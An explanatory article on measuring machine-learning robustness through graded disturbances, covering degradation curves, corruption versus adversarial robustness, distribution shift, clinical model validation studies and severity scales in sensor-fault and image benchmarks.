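# Testing model robustness with graded disturbances

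## What does a graded disturbance test measure that held-out accuracy does not?

A graded disturbance test measures how much performance a machine-learning model loses as its input data get worse. The tester takes test cases with known answers, adds a defined flaw (such as noise in a photograph, drift in a sensor or typing errors in a question) and scores the model again, then repeats the process with stronger versions of the same flaw. Researchers run such tests on image classifiers, models that forecast sensor readings, robot controllers and language models. They usually also run an older and much more common test, which measures held-out accuracy, the model's accuracy on undisturbed cases that the developers kept out of training.

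### Held-out testing

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the function's outputs match the known answers for a collection of examples, the training data. A close match proves little, because a flexible enough model can memorise the answers. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares this to a student who memorises past exam papers, and who gets full marks if the same questions come up but may do badly on new ones.

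Developers therefore split their data three ways. They fit the parameters on the training data, use validation data to choose between versions of the model, and keep the test data for a single measurement at the end. The third set is needed because the best of many versions wins partly by luck, so its validation score overstates how well it performs. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* describe an example from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction contests. One competitor reached second place by repeatedly tuning a model against the public leaderboard. When the organisers re-ranked the entries on a second, unseen test set, that entry dropped below one of the simple baselines.

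The usual score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of test cases it gets right, so 900 correct out of 1,000 is 90%. Forecasts are rarely exactly right, so forecasters use the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. A lower MSE is better. If a model forecasts 21 and 17 degrees for two days that both turn out to be 20, its errors are 1 and 3 degrees, and the MSE is (1 + 9) / 2 = 5.

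Neither score matters much for its own sake, because the test cases are over and done with. What people want to know about is future cases, and to get there they need the idea of a probability distribution. Take a model that reads road signs from a car's camera. Some inputs are common (a stop sign in daylight) and some are rare (a stop sign at dusk, half under snow). A distribution $p(x,y)$ assigns a probability to every combination of an input $x$ and its right answer $y$. If $L(y, f(x))$ is the penalty when the model $f$ answers $f(x)$ and the truth is $y$, the quantity of interest is the expected penalty over that distribution, the generalization error:

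$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[L(y, f(x))]$$

We don't know $p$, so we can't compute this directly, but we can estimate it by averaging the penalties on $M$ test cases. If the cases are drawn from $p$, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average across test sets, though too high on some and too low on others. With 1,000 cases and a true accuracy of 90%, it is typically off by about one percentage point.

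A held-out accuracy of 90% suggests that the model should get about nine in ten new cases right, provided those cases arrive in the same way the test cases did. That condition includes stationarity, the assumption that the process generating the data stays the same over time. The University of Edinburgh notes call the whole condition "a big assumption, which is usually wrong". Dive into Deep Learning says that without it, or some other assumption in its place, nothing follows about how the model will do on new data.

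Held-out testing became the standard way to judge models. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes splitting the data as the one trick the field depends on, but also lists the complaint that test-set scores give a skewed picture of what models can do. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that the best methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits. That is about thirteen errors in ten thousand, so the clean test can barely distinguish one good model from another.

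### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose two models, A and B, each sort photographs of road signs into ten kinds, and both get 900 of 1,000 held-out photographs right. The tester then adds random speckle, like that from a camera in poor light, to every photograph at five strengths. The tester does not retrain the models, and the right answers stay the same, since a speckled stop sign is still a stop sign.

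| Noise level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 89% | 88% |
| 2 | 87% | 61% |
| 3 | 84% | 42% |
| 4 | 80% | 30% |
| 5 | 75% | 24% |

Plotting each column against the noise level gives a degradation curve. Model A's curve falls gradually and ends 15 points below its start. Model B's curve is nearly flat up to level 1, falls 27 points between levels 1 and 2, and ends at 24%. Blind guessing among ten equally common signs would give 10%.

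The clean test could not reveal this, and a test at a single noise level might have missed it too. At level 1 the models differ by one point, about what chance alone would produce with 1,000 photographs. A test at level 5 alone would have shown the gap but not the level at which it opens, which an operator needs to know. An operator who requires 80% accuracy can use A up to level 4 but B only up to level 1, so B is adequate if the cameras never produce more than level 1 noise.

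In *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin (2021) of MIT's federally funded Lincoln Laboratory recommended plots of this kind to evaluators in the US Department of Defense. Their "robustness curves" plot performance against the size of the perturbation. They advise favouring the model that tolerates the larger perturbation before it drops below a required level of performance, even if it makes somewhat more errors on clean data. The two curves in the paper are illustrative sketches, not measurements. The advice suits their readers, who expect messy data in the field, better than it suits someone whose inputs are reliably clean.

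Measured curves can resemble B's. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, at three severity levels. With a shaking camera, the success rate of one such model, AVA-VLA, fell from 63% to 56.5% and then to 27%. Curves can also rise. With a distracting object in the scene, the same model's success rate went from 67.5% to 66% and then to 70.5%. *LIBERO-MOR* flags such reversals and attributes them to how the model and its surroundings interact during a task, without concluding that the severity levels are in the wrong order. The rise could also be partly luck. Either way, the two ends of a degradation curve are not enough to infer its shape safely, so it needs to be measured at several points.

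Real models can also tie on clean data, as A and B do. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On clean test images the fifty models were practically equal, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7%, and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. Clean accuracy barely predicted which models would do better on the pixelated images.

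The differences between these fifty models are still far smaller than the difference between A and B. All fifty did badly on pixelated images, some slightly worse than others. For brightness changes, the standard deviation across models was only 0.3 points. The reported results cover only the strongest severity level, so they show the end of each curve but not its shape. Still, the experiment shows that models with equal held-out accuracy can perform differently under a disturbance, even when they were produced by the same training procedure.

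### Robustness and inherent performance

Inherent performance is how well a model does on clean data, and robustness is how well it keeps that performance when someone disturbs the inputs or the conditions change. Models A and B have the same inherent performance but very different robustness.

A third model, C, scores 70% on clean photographs and 70, 69, 68, 67 and 66% at the five noise levels. C loses four points in all and A loses fifteen, so C is the most robust of the three by that measure. But A is more accurate than C at every level, including the last, where A scores 75%. B is well ahead of C at level 1 and behind it from level 2 onwards. Recommending C because it loses the fewest points would therefore be a mistake. A model that answered "stop sign" to every photograph would lose no points, because its accuracy would be 10% with or without noise.

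*Quantifying Robustness* (Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues, 2025) compares a forecasting model's error on disturbed data with its error on clean data, and notes that this comparison does not measure the model's inherent performance. Some models rank very differently on the two measures. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tested models that use other sensors to estimate a quantity that is hard to measure directly, such as heart rate or tyre temperature. ModernTCN performed best on clean data but was the least robust, with an average error under sensor faults of about 2.1 times its clean error. PatchTSMixer was among the weakest on clean data, but its error under faults rose to only about 1.4 times its clean error.

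The philosophers of science Freiesleben and Grote (2023) propose in *Beyond generalization* that a claim of robustness should name what is meant to stay stable, what changes, the range over which it changes, and how much movement is tolerated. In the road-sign example, accuracy is meant to stay stable while the noise in the photographs changes. With a tolerance of ten points, A is robust over levels 1 to 4 and B over level 1 only. With a tolerance of five points, A is robust only up to level 2. Calling A "robust" without giving the range and tolerance therefore leaves out most of what a buyer would want to know.

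Freiesleben and Grote also hold that a model must perform well under training conditions before its robustness matters. If a model fails there, they write, "robustness is the least of its problems". Graded disturbance tests therefore supplement held-out testing but don't replace it. They start from the clean score, which is the held-out score.

### Chance disturbances and attacks

The tester in the example chose the speckle without looking at either model. Much of the research on robustness works the other way round and searches for the change that will defeat a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two side by side in a few formulas. They begin with ordinary accuracy, the probability that classifier $f$ gives the right answer on a case from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$:

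$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,(f(x)=y)$$

Next they take a set $C$ of corruptions, such as blur, fog or noise, each with a probability that approximates how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is the accuracy one gets on average over those corruptions:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\,\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum. Here $\delta$ is a small change added to the input, and $b$ is a budget that limits its size:

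$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\,(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

Taken literally, this last formula applies the same bad $\delta$ to every input. In practice, as Brown and colleagues describe, an optimisation procedure computes a separate worst $\delta$ for each input.

A model's average accuracy under random disturbances can be far higher than its accuracy under the worst disturbance of the same strength. Suppose that for one photograph, 999 out of 1,000 speckle patterns of a given strength leave the model's answer correct. The model is then right 99.9% of the time under random speckle, but an attacker who can find the remaining pattern can make it wrong every time.

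Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, argue that a model that resists adversarial attack does not necessarily withstand ordinary noise. Some adversarial measures score a prediction by its distance to the nearest input that would get a different answer, but that distance doesn't reflect how likely random error is to push the input in that direction. For example, a temperature reading may be only a tenth of a degree from the point where a fog forecast flips and still be safe if the thermometer is accurate to a hundredth, while a wind reading much further from its own flipping point may be less safe if the gauge is poor. Brown and colleagues ask evaluators to report results for both adversarial and random disturbances, with the worst-case curve as a lower bound on performance. They ask for that curve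 even where nobody expects an attacker, because it may expose weaknesses that random noise would seldom reveal.

Averages also have a weakness, because someone has to choose how to weight the conditions. The definition of corruption robustness calls for real-world frequencies, which are seldom known. ImageNet-C, the test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich built, has fifteen kinds of corruption at five severities each. Their summary score weights every kind equally, so frost on the lens counts as much as a dim room, even if one is much more common. The choice of weights can change the averages a good deal. In the road-sign example, A averages 83% and B 49% if all five noise levels count equally. If 90% of photographs have level 1 noise and the rest are spread evenly over levels 2 to 5, the averages are about 88% and 83%. Both pairs come from the same two curves, so an operator who has the curves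 can recalculate the averages for their own cameras.

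## Why does a model that passed its held-out test get worse after deployment?

A held-out test measures accuracy on data the developers have already collected, but a deployed model works on data that arrive later. An unchanged model can lose accuracy because the road signs, patients or machines have changed, or because someone now records them differently.

### Where stationarity enters

The goal of training is a low generalization error. For a forecaster, Windmann and colleagues write this as a search through a set $F$ of possible models:

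$$\min_{f\in F}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\mu(f(\mathcal{X}),\mathcal{Y})]$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is a stretch of sensor readings, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the stretch that follows it, and $\mu$ is the penalty, or loss. The formula has no term for time, so it assumes stationarity. Windmann and colleagues expect that assumption to fail in most real applications, because operating conditions change and equipment wears out.

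Putting dates in makes the problem visible. Let $R_0(f)$ be the model's expected loss under the distribution at the time of data collection, and $R_t(f)$ its expected loss at a time $t$ after deployment. The average loss on the test set, $\hat{R}_0(f)$, is an estimate of $R_0(f)$. The operator wants to know $R_t(f)$, and the difference has two parts:

$$R_t(f)-\hat{R}_0(f)=\big[R_t(f)-R_0(f)\big]+\big[R_0(f)-\hat{R}_0(f)\big]$$

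The right-hand bracket is random sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. The left-hand bracket doesn't depend on the test set. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time under the old distribution and 80% under the new one. A test with 1,000 cases will usually give a figure between 88% and 92%, and a test with 100,000 cases a figure between 89.8% and 90.2%. Both figures are about ten points higher than the model's accuracy under the new distribution. Brown and colleagues similarly warn evaluators that although more samples reduce the random variation in an estimate, a test set that doesn't represent conditions in the field biases it in a direction that nobody knows in advance.

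### Four ways for the data to change

*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) uses three standard terms for changes in a distribution: covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

In covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, so $p(x)$ changes, but the right answer to each input stays the same, so $p(y\mid x)$ does not. Suppose a road-sign model is right on 95% of daytime photographs and 70% of night-time ones. If 80% of the test photographs are taken in daytime, its test accuracy is 90%. In winter, when half the photographs are taken at night, its accuracy drops to 82.5%.

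Label shift is a change in how common each answer is. Suppose a hospital model raises an alarm for 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected ones. Among 1,000 patients with 100 infections, it raises 90 correct alarms and 90 false ones. If infections fall to 10 in 1,000, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so the share of alarms that are correct drops from 50% to about 8%. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases, so an operator who watched only accuracy would miss this drop.

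Concept drift changes the relation between input and answer, $p(y\mid x)$. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) mentions the phrase "neural network attack", which was once used mainly in computer security and gradually became more common in machine learning. Suppose 80 of every 100 papers with this phrase in the title were about security when the developers trained a model, and 30 of every 100 are now. A model that always answers "security" for these papers would fall from 80% accuracy to 30%, and a more careful reading of the titles would not prevent the drop.

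With a measurement fault, the world stays the same and only the record is wrong. For example, a model may have learned that the temperature falls by one degree each hour in the evening. The air is at 20 degrees, but the thermometer has drifted and shows 23. The model forecasts 22, the air cools to 19 as usual, and the squared error is 9 instead of 0. This looks like concept drift in the recorded data, because a reading of 23 used to be followed by 22 and is now followed by 19. The records alone may not show whether the weather or the thermometer has changed.

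Real-world conditions usually change in several ways at once. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* describes models that were trained on radiology reports from 2017 and then applied to reports from 2018 to 2022. The patients' ages, the frequency of fractures, the length and vocabulary of the reports, and the software versions all changed. Any of these changes, or others, could have caused a difference in score between the two periods.

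### Evidence from time-ordered data

Yao and colleagues trained models for six tasks on older data, then tested them on both newer data and held-out cases from the training period. Most scores in the table are accuracies. For predicting hospital deaths, they used the AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor (50% for guessing).

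| Task | Training period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Sex of pupils in yearbook photos | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of scientific papers | 53.8% | 45.9% |

Every score fell, and none of the special training methods tested was consistently better than ordinary training. The decline was not always steady, though. Models trained on yearbook photos from before 1970 did better on photos from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986.

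These figures don't show how common decline is, because datasets were chosen partly for having a large drop. Yao and colleagues attribute the drops to the changed distribution, not to differences in difficulty between periods. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) is more cautious about such gaps. Classes that were once easy to separate can come to overlap, which makes the later data harder for any model, and part of the gap can reflect a delay in adapting to new data rather than a complete failure to generalise.

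In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues combined four standard types of model with each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, which made 128 pairs. They did not choose datasets because performance dropped on them. For each pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year of data before a random date and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They then divided the later MSE by the MSE at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means the error doubled.

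They found degradation in 91% of the pairs. They don't specify how large a rise in error counted as degradation, so the figure suggests that decline was common in these data but doesn't show how serious it usually was. Some models hardly changed in several years, some got slowly worse, and some worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one dataset a neural network began to fail after a good first year, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout.

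The expected error of a fixed model can rise only if the data it receives have changed in some way. Vela and colleagues nevertheless conclude that data drift cannot explain the decline by itself, and that the causes need correcting in the models. Their comparison shows that the choice of model affects how much a change in the data harms performance. However, their datasets were only free of abrupt jumps in the quantity to predict, which is a much weaker condition than stationarity. Seasonal changes are enough to make data non-stationary, and a weather model trained on only three months of data had higher, more regular peaks of error than the same model trained on a full year.

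Holzinger and Colletti trained a range of neural networks on yearbook portraits, Amazon reviews and scientific abstracts. For each cut-off date, they trained every network on all data up to that date and scored it on every earlier and later period. The networks with the highest accuracy within the training period declined fastest. Large pretrained networks, left unchanged except for a small new output stage, started with lower accuracy and declined more gradually. Holzinger and Colletti think the more accurate networks relied on fine details that separate the classes well in one period but change the fastest. A held-out test would favour the networks that decline fastest, although their higher starting accuracy can still leave them ahead of the others.

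### Evidence from hospitals

In a working hospital, the data feed can also go wrong. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) followed a model that predicts which patients will catch a *Clostridioides difficile* infection during their stay. The model was trained on admissions between 2013 and 2017. Its AUROC was 0.778 on 2019–20 records from a research database and 0.767 on live data from 26,864 hospital stays between July 2020 and June 2021.

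It would be natural to blame the small drop on new patients and new routines, especially in a pandemic year. To check, the researchers waited until the live period was over, extracted the same stays from the research database and ran the model again. This time it scored 0.783. The drop therefore splits into a part due to the change of year and a part due to the live feed:

$$0.778-0.767=\underbrace{(0.778-0.783)}_{\text{change of year: }-0.005}+\underbrace{(0.783-0.767)}_{\text{live feed: }0.016}$$

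By this measure the model did slightly better in the new year, and the whole loss came from the live feed. Medication histories caused much of it. In the first half of the live period, replacing the live medication histories with the database versions raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787.

The main cause of the decline looks different under the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It worsened from 0.163 to 0.186 with the change of year, and then only to 0.189 with the live feed. The AUROC drop could also be due to chance, since only 188 patients caught the infection and the 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.033 to 0.056. The method of running the model twice on the same period is more convincing than these numbers.

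Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that the developer had reported. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, so a small sample was not the reason for the gap.

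However, this is poor evidence for a changing distribution. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores from after that moment. Because the two figures compare the model's predictions with different sets of answers, they can't show how much the patients had changed.

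*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using one definition of sepsis everywhere. It compares the original model with its successor on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across health systems for the original and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the successor. The definition of sepsis can't explain differences that large between sites, but the patients and hospital routines can. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the successor, one site would have to set the alarm at a score of 14 and another at 37. The study compares places rather than dates, but a hospital that relies on a test result from elsewhere has the same problem as one that relies on an old test result.

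Even a large fall in performance over time can be hard to explain. *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections (2020–2024)* describes a model for recognising infections that resist all the usual drugs. In cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest, the model reached an AUROC of 0.924 on cases from 2020 to 2023. On 60 cases from 2024 it reached 0.586. The share of resistant cases had also halved, from 75.7% to 37.6%, but this can't fully explain the fall, because AUROC compares one resistant case with one non-resistant case at a time and so doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Either the cases had come to look different, or the cross-validation score was too high to begin with.

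### Drummond's proposal

Well before these studies, Drummond argued in *Making Evaluation Robust but Robust to What?* that evaluators should stop treating the test set as a random sample of the future and should routinely test robustness to changed probabilities. He wanted models whose performance would not change greatly when the probabilities changed slightly. He also wanted a simple adjustment to be enough to restore a model's performance when only the frequencies of some variables change and the dependencies between inputs and answer stay constant.

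Drummond decides which frequencies to vary by looking at what causes what. A heart attack causes chest pain and sweating, so unless the disease changes, these symptoms become more common only if heart attacks do. Smoking, age and obesity cause heart attacks and can change independently. Smoking was falling while the population grew older and heavier. He proposes resampling the test cases with different proportions of each risk factor and scoring the model on each resampled set.

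Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 92% of non-smokers and 80% of smokers. If 30% of the test set are smokers, its accuracy is 88.4%. Resampling the test set to 10% smokers raises accuracy to 90.8%, and resampling to 50% lowers it to 86%. Plotting accuracy against the share of smokers gives a degradation curve, with that share in place of the noise level. The evaluator could then report a range for future accuracy that covers plausible changes in the share of smokers as well as sampling error.

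Drummond warns against varying everything at once, because most classifiers would do badly and a test harsher than any likely future conditions would be counterproductive. His paper is a position statement without experiments. The method only works if someone knows the causal structure and the test set has enough cases of each kind. It also requires the relation between risk factors and disease to remain stable, and he suggests testing only small changes to that relation.

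### What an injected disturbance can imitate

Resampling changes the mix of cases and leaves each case alone. An injected disturbance does the reverse. In the notation of Windmann and colleagues, added noise of severity $s$ turns a case $(X,Y)$ into

$$(X+s\mathcal{Z},\ Y)$$

where $\mathcal{Z}$ is random noise. The input changes and the answer $Y$ stays. Most of their disturbances work like this, because nobody wants a model to forecast a broken sensor's false readings. A gap in the data is an exception: the model has to forecast from the last readings available, so the stretch it must predict changes too.

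Disturbances of this type work well for testing measurement faults, such as the drifting thermometer, and changes in the world that make an input harder to read without altering its meaning, such as fog in front of a road sign. They don't work for concept drift. A tester could add typing errors to the paper titles at five levels of severity, but the answer key would still list the outdated answer, "security", so a model that kept giving that answer would get a perfect robustness score.

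A deployed model can also influence the data used to judge it, which a fixed test set cannot capture. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having a suspected infection only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alarm may prompt a doctor to do both, which makes the alarm more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, though sepsis rates at the four sites did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced. Adding noise to old patient records would not reveal this effect, because the doctors in those records have already acted. Ötles and colleagues avoided it by hiding the scores from clinical staff.

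### Time-ordered tests and monitoring

Developers can include real changes in a test by training on earlier data and testing on later data, as in *Wild-Time*. *TabReD* (2024) compares random and time-ordered splits for models that work on tables of data, and finds that the choice of split changes both the ranking of methods and the gaps between them. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables, did relatively better on random splits. This may be because a random split puts cases from the same dates into both training and test data, which gives the trees information they would not have after deployment.

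Splitting by time also has a drawback, because setting aside the most recent data for choosing between models leaves only older data for training. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) finds that models usually do worse with this split than with a random one, and proposes an improved time-based split that eliminates the difference.

A time-ordered test can include all the kinds of change described above, including concept drift, but it covers only one period and mixes their effects. When testers inject a disturbance, they know the cause and can increase the severity, but only for faults that someone thought to simulate. The two methods are easy to combine. Windmann and colleagues train, tune and test on consecutive stretches of each sensor record, discard some data near the boundaries, and then add disturbances to the last stretch. Their clean score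 therefore already includes the effect of any drift between the stretches.

Monitoring means continuing to measure the model after deployment. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats reliability as something to track from one time window to the next, and weighs the benefits of intervening against the drawbacks. Monitoring can detect changes that nobody foresaw, but only after they have begun to affect users. It also requires the correct answers, which may arrive late or be influenced by the model itself, as with sepsis alarms.

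Monitoring a model's inputs is quicker than checking its predictions because it doesn't require known outcomes, but it can miss a decline. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports a check on 152 later patients. Neither the model's six inputs nor the frequency of severe thirst differed significantly from the original data, and the AUROC was still 0.88. But the predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme. A monitor that looked only at the inputs would have raised no alarm, though with only 152 patients, a moderate change in the inputs could have gone undetected.

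## How is a disturbance given a severity scale?

To add a fault to test data, a tester needs a rule that changes the data and a number that sets the size of the change. The rule for a drifting thermometer is simply to add the same amount to every reading, but that amount is harder to choose. An offset of 0.01 °C would leave almost any forecast intact and one of 50 °C would ruin it, so the result depends heavily on which offsets the tester tries.

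### The disturbance function

In their 2025 framework for testing forecasting models, Windmann and colleagues combine the rule and the number in a disturbance function:

$$d(s,X,Y)=\big(X_d^{(s)},\,Y_d^{(s)}\big)$$

Each disturbance is a function that takes a severity $s$ between 0 and 1, a stretch of sensor readings $X$, and the stretch $Y$ that the model has to forecast, and returns disturbed versions of $X$ and $Y$. At $s=0$ nothing changes, and at $s=1$ the disturbance has its "maximum realistic intensity". The framework has ten of these functions. Eight cover drift, a fading signal, noise, a frozen sensor, missing data, an outlier, and sampling that is too fast or too slow. The other two are for sensors with a few fixed states, such as a valve that is open or closed. One puts the sensor in an invalid state, and the other makes it flicker between two valid ones.

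Sensors record in different units, so the researchers first standardise the data. From each reading they subtract the sensor's average and divide by its standard deviation, both calculated from the training data. A standardised reading of 2 is two standard deviations above average, whether the sensor measures degrees or litres. The same number can therefore set the size of a fault on any sensor.

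*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, which gives each fault a numerical severity scale. The table applies four of its faults at $s=0.4$ to an invented thermometer whose readings have a standard deviation of 5 °C.

| Fault at severity 0.4 | Six hourly readings (°C) |
|---|---|
| None | 20, 21, 23, 24, 23, 21 |
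| Noise | 21.0, 19.0, 23.6, 26.4, 22.2, 21.2 |
| Drift | 21.5, 22.5, 24.5, 25.5, 24.5, 22.5 |
| Stuck sensor | 20, 21, 21, 21, 23, 21 |
| Missing data | 20, 21, 21, 24, 23, 21 |

To add noise, the computer draws a random number for each reading from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies that number by 0.4 standard deviations, which is 2 °C in this example, and adds the result to the reading. The draws were 0.5, −1.0, 0.3, 1.2, −0.4 and 0.1.

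The drift disturbance adds the same offset to every reading. The largest offset on the scale is 0.75 standard deviations, so a severity of $s=0.4$ gives 0.30 standard deviations, or 1.5 °C. Despite the name, the offset does not grow over time. This is a reasonable simplification if a sensor drifts over months and the model only sees the last few days.

For a stuck sensor, severity sets how long the fault lasts. In the example, the fault affects 40% of the readings after the first, or two of five, and its starting point is random. Here it starts at the third reading, so the third and fourth readings repeat the second.

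Missing data works similarly, but the gap covers at most half of the readings, so at $s=0.4$ it covers 20%, or one reading. The computer fills the gap with the last valid value, as many live systems do, without flagging this to the model. On a single sensor, a gap therefore looks just like a short freeze, but a gap affects all sensors at the same time, whereas stuck sensors freeze separately.

### Eight faults and their endpoints

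In SensorFault-Bench, each fault has one parameter $\theta$, such as the size of the offset. The severity map moves it in a straight line from a harmless value to the strongest one tested:

$$\theta(s)=\theta^{\min}+s\,(\theta^{\max}-\theta^{\min})$$

The last column of the table applies this map to the thermometer, now with the 96 hourly readings that the benchmark's models receive. SD stands for standard deviation.

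| Fault | What severity controls | $s=0$ | $s=1$ | Thermometer at $s=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Constant offset | 0 | 0.75 SD | +1.5 °C |
| Attenuation | Factor applied to distance from average | 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Noise | Typical size of random error | 0 | 1 SD | 2 °C |
| Spike | Jump in a single reading | 0 | 7.5 SD | +15 °C |
| TimeStretch | Slowing of half the readings | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |
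| TimeCompress | Speeding up of half the readings | 1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| StuckSensor | Share of readings frozen | 0 | 1 | 38 hours |
| MissingData | Share of readings lost | 0 | 0.5 | 19 hours |

Attenuation imitates a sensor that responds too weakly. Because it multiplies standardised readings, it pulls them towards the sensor's average rather than towards zero degrees. If the thermometer averages 15 °C, a true 25 °C becomes 22 °C at $s=0.4$.

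The two timing faults imitate a clock that runs at the wrong rate. Stretching by a factor of 2 turns the readings 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 into 10, 15, 20, 25, 30. Compression (TimeCompress) moves through the readings too quickly, and if it runs out of them, it repeats the last one. These repeats fill on average about 4% of the altered stretch at $s=0.25$, 20% at $s=0.5$, and 86% at $s=1$. As $s$ increases, compression therefore changes from a test of a fast clock to mostly a test of a stuck sensor. This did not affect the benchmark's main scores, which depend on each model's most harmful fault, because that fault was never TimeCompress.

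A single severity number also doesn't indicate the direction of a disturbance. Drift and spikes in SensorFault-Bench are always upward, though a real thermometer can also read too low. When Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues reversed the direction of both faults, the same models remained the most robust on each dataset.

### Strength and extent

Severity in SensorFault-Bench also controls how many sensors fail. Apart from MissingData, which always affects every sensor, each fault hits a random selection. If $m$ sensors record continuous quantities, the number that fail at any severity above zero is

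$$k(s)=1+\big\lfloor s\,(\lceil m/2\rceil-1)\big\rfloor$$

where $\lfloor\ \rfloor$ means rounding down and $\lceil\ \rceil$ rounding up. One dataset, ETTh1, comes from an electricity transformer with seven sensors. At $s=0.4$ the formula gives $1+\lfloor 0.4\times 3\rfloor=2$, so drift adds 0.30 standard deviations to two of the seven. Another dataset, Traffic, has 862 road sensors, and at the same severity 173 of them drift.

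Doubling the severity therefore more than doubles the disturbance. On Traffic, going from $s=0.4$ to $s=0.8$ raises the offset from 0.30 to 0.60 standard deviations and the number of drifting sensors from 173 to 345, so the sum of the squared offsets grows about eightfold. On ETTh1, the number of failing sensors rises from one to two at $s=1/3$ and from two to three at $s=2/3$. A sudden drop in performance at one of these points could be due to the additional failed sensor rather than the model reaching the limit of what it can tolerate.

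To separate strength from extent, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues repeated the tests with a fixed share of sensors failing at every severity. On data from a wind turbine with 65 sensors, an average of 16.5 sensors fail under the standard rule, and one of the repeats had 17 fail at every severity. In that repeat, the ratio of the models' error under the most harmful fault to their error on clean data was 0.07 lower on average, probably because the standard rule combines the strongest faults with the largest number of failing sensors. With half the sensors failing at every severity, the ratio was 0.07 higher than under the standard rule.

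The choice of rule changes the scores but had little effect on the broader findings. On all four datasets, every model's most harmful fault stayed in the same class (wrong values, wrong timing or lost data). The researchers say the rule sets the test's difficulty and does not estimate how many sensors fail together in practice. They mention a buoy on which a low battery affected every temperature sensor at once, which is more sensors than the rule allows for any fault except missing data.

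The 2025 framework instead disturbs 10% of the sensors at every severity. A severity of 0.4 therefore means a different test in each benchmark, even for noise, where the random error is the same size.

### Scales for images, speech and tables

Image testers usually work with a few fixed levels. The fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, at five levels each, give 75 altered copies of the ImageNet validation photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich drew the corruptions from four groups:

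- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (as in poor light), shot noise (from the random arrival of light particles) and impulse noise (stray pixels from bit errors).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each kind of disturbance has its own settings, so the levels have no common unit. Level 3 fog is thicker than level 2 fog, but it isn't comparable to level 3 blur. Where possible, disturbances also vary within a level. For example, each photograph gets its own fog cloud. The images are stored as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a photograph with added noise also has slight compression damage.

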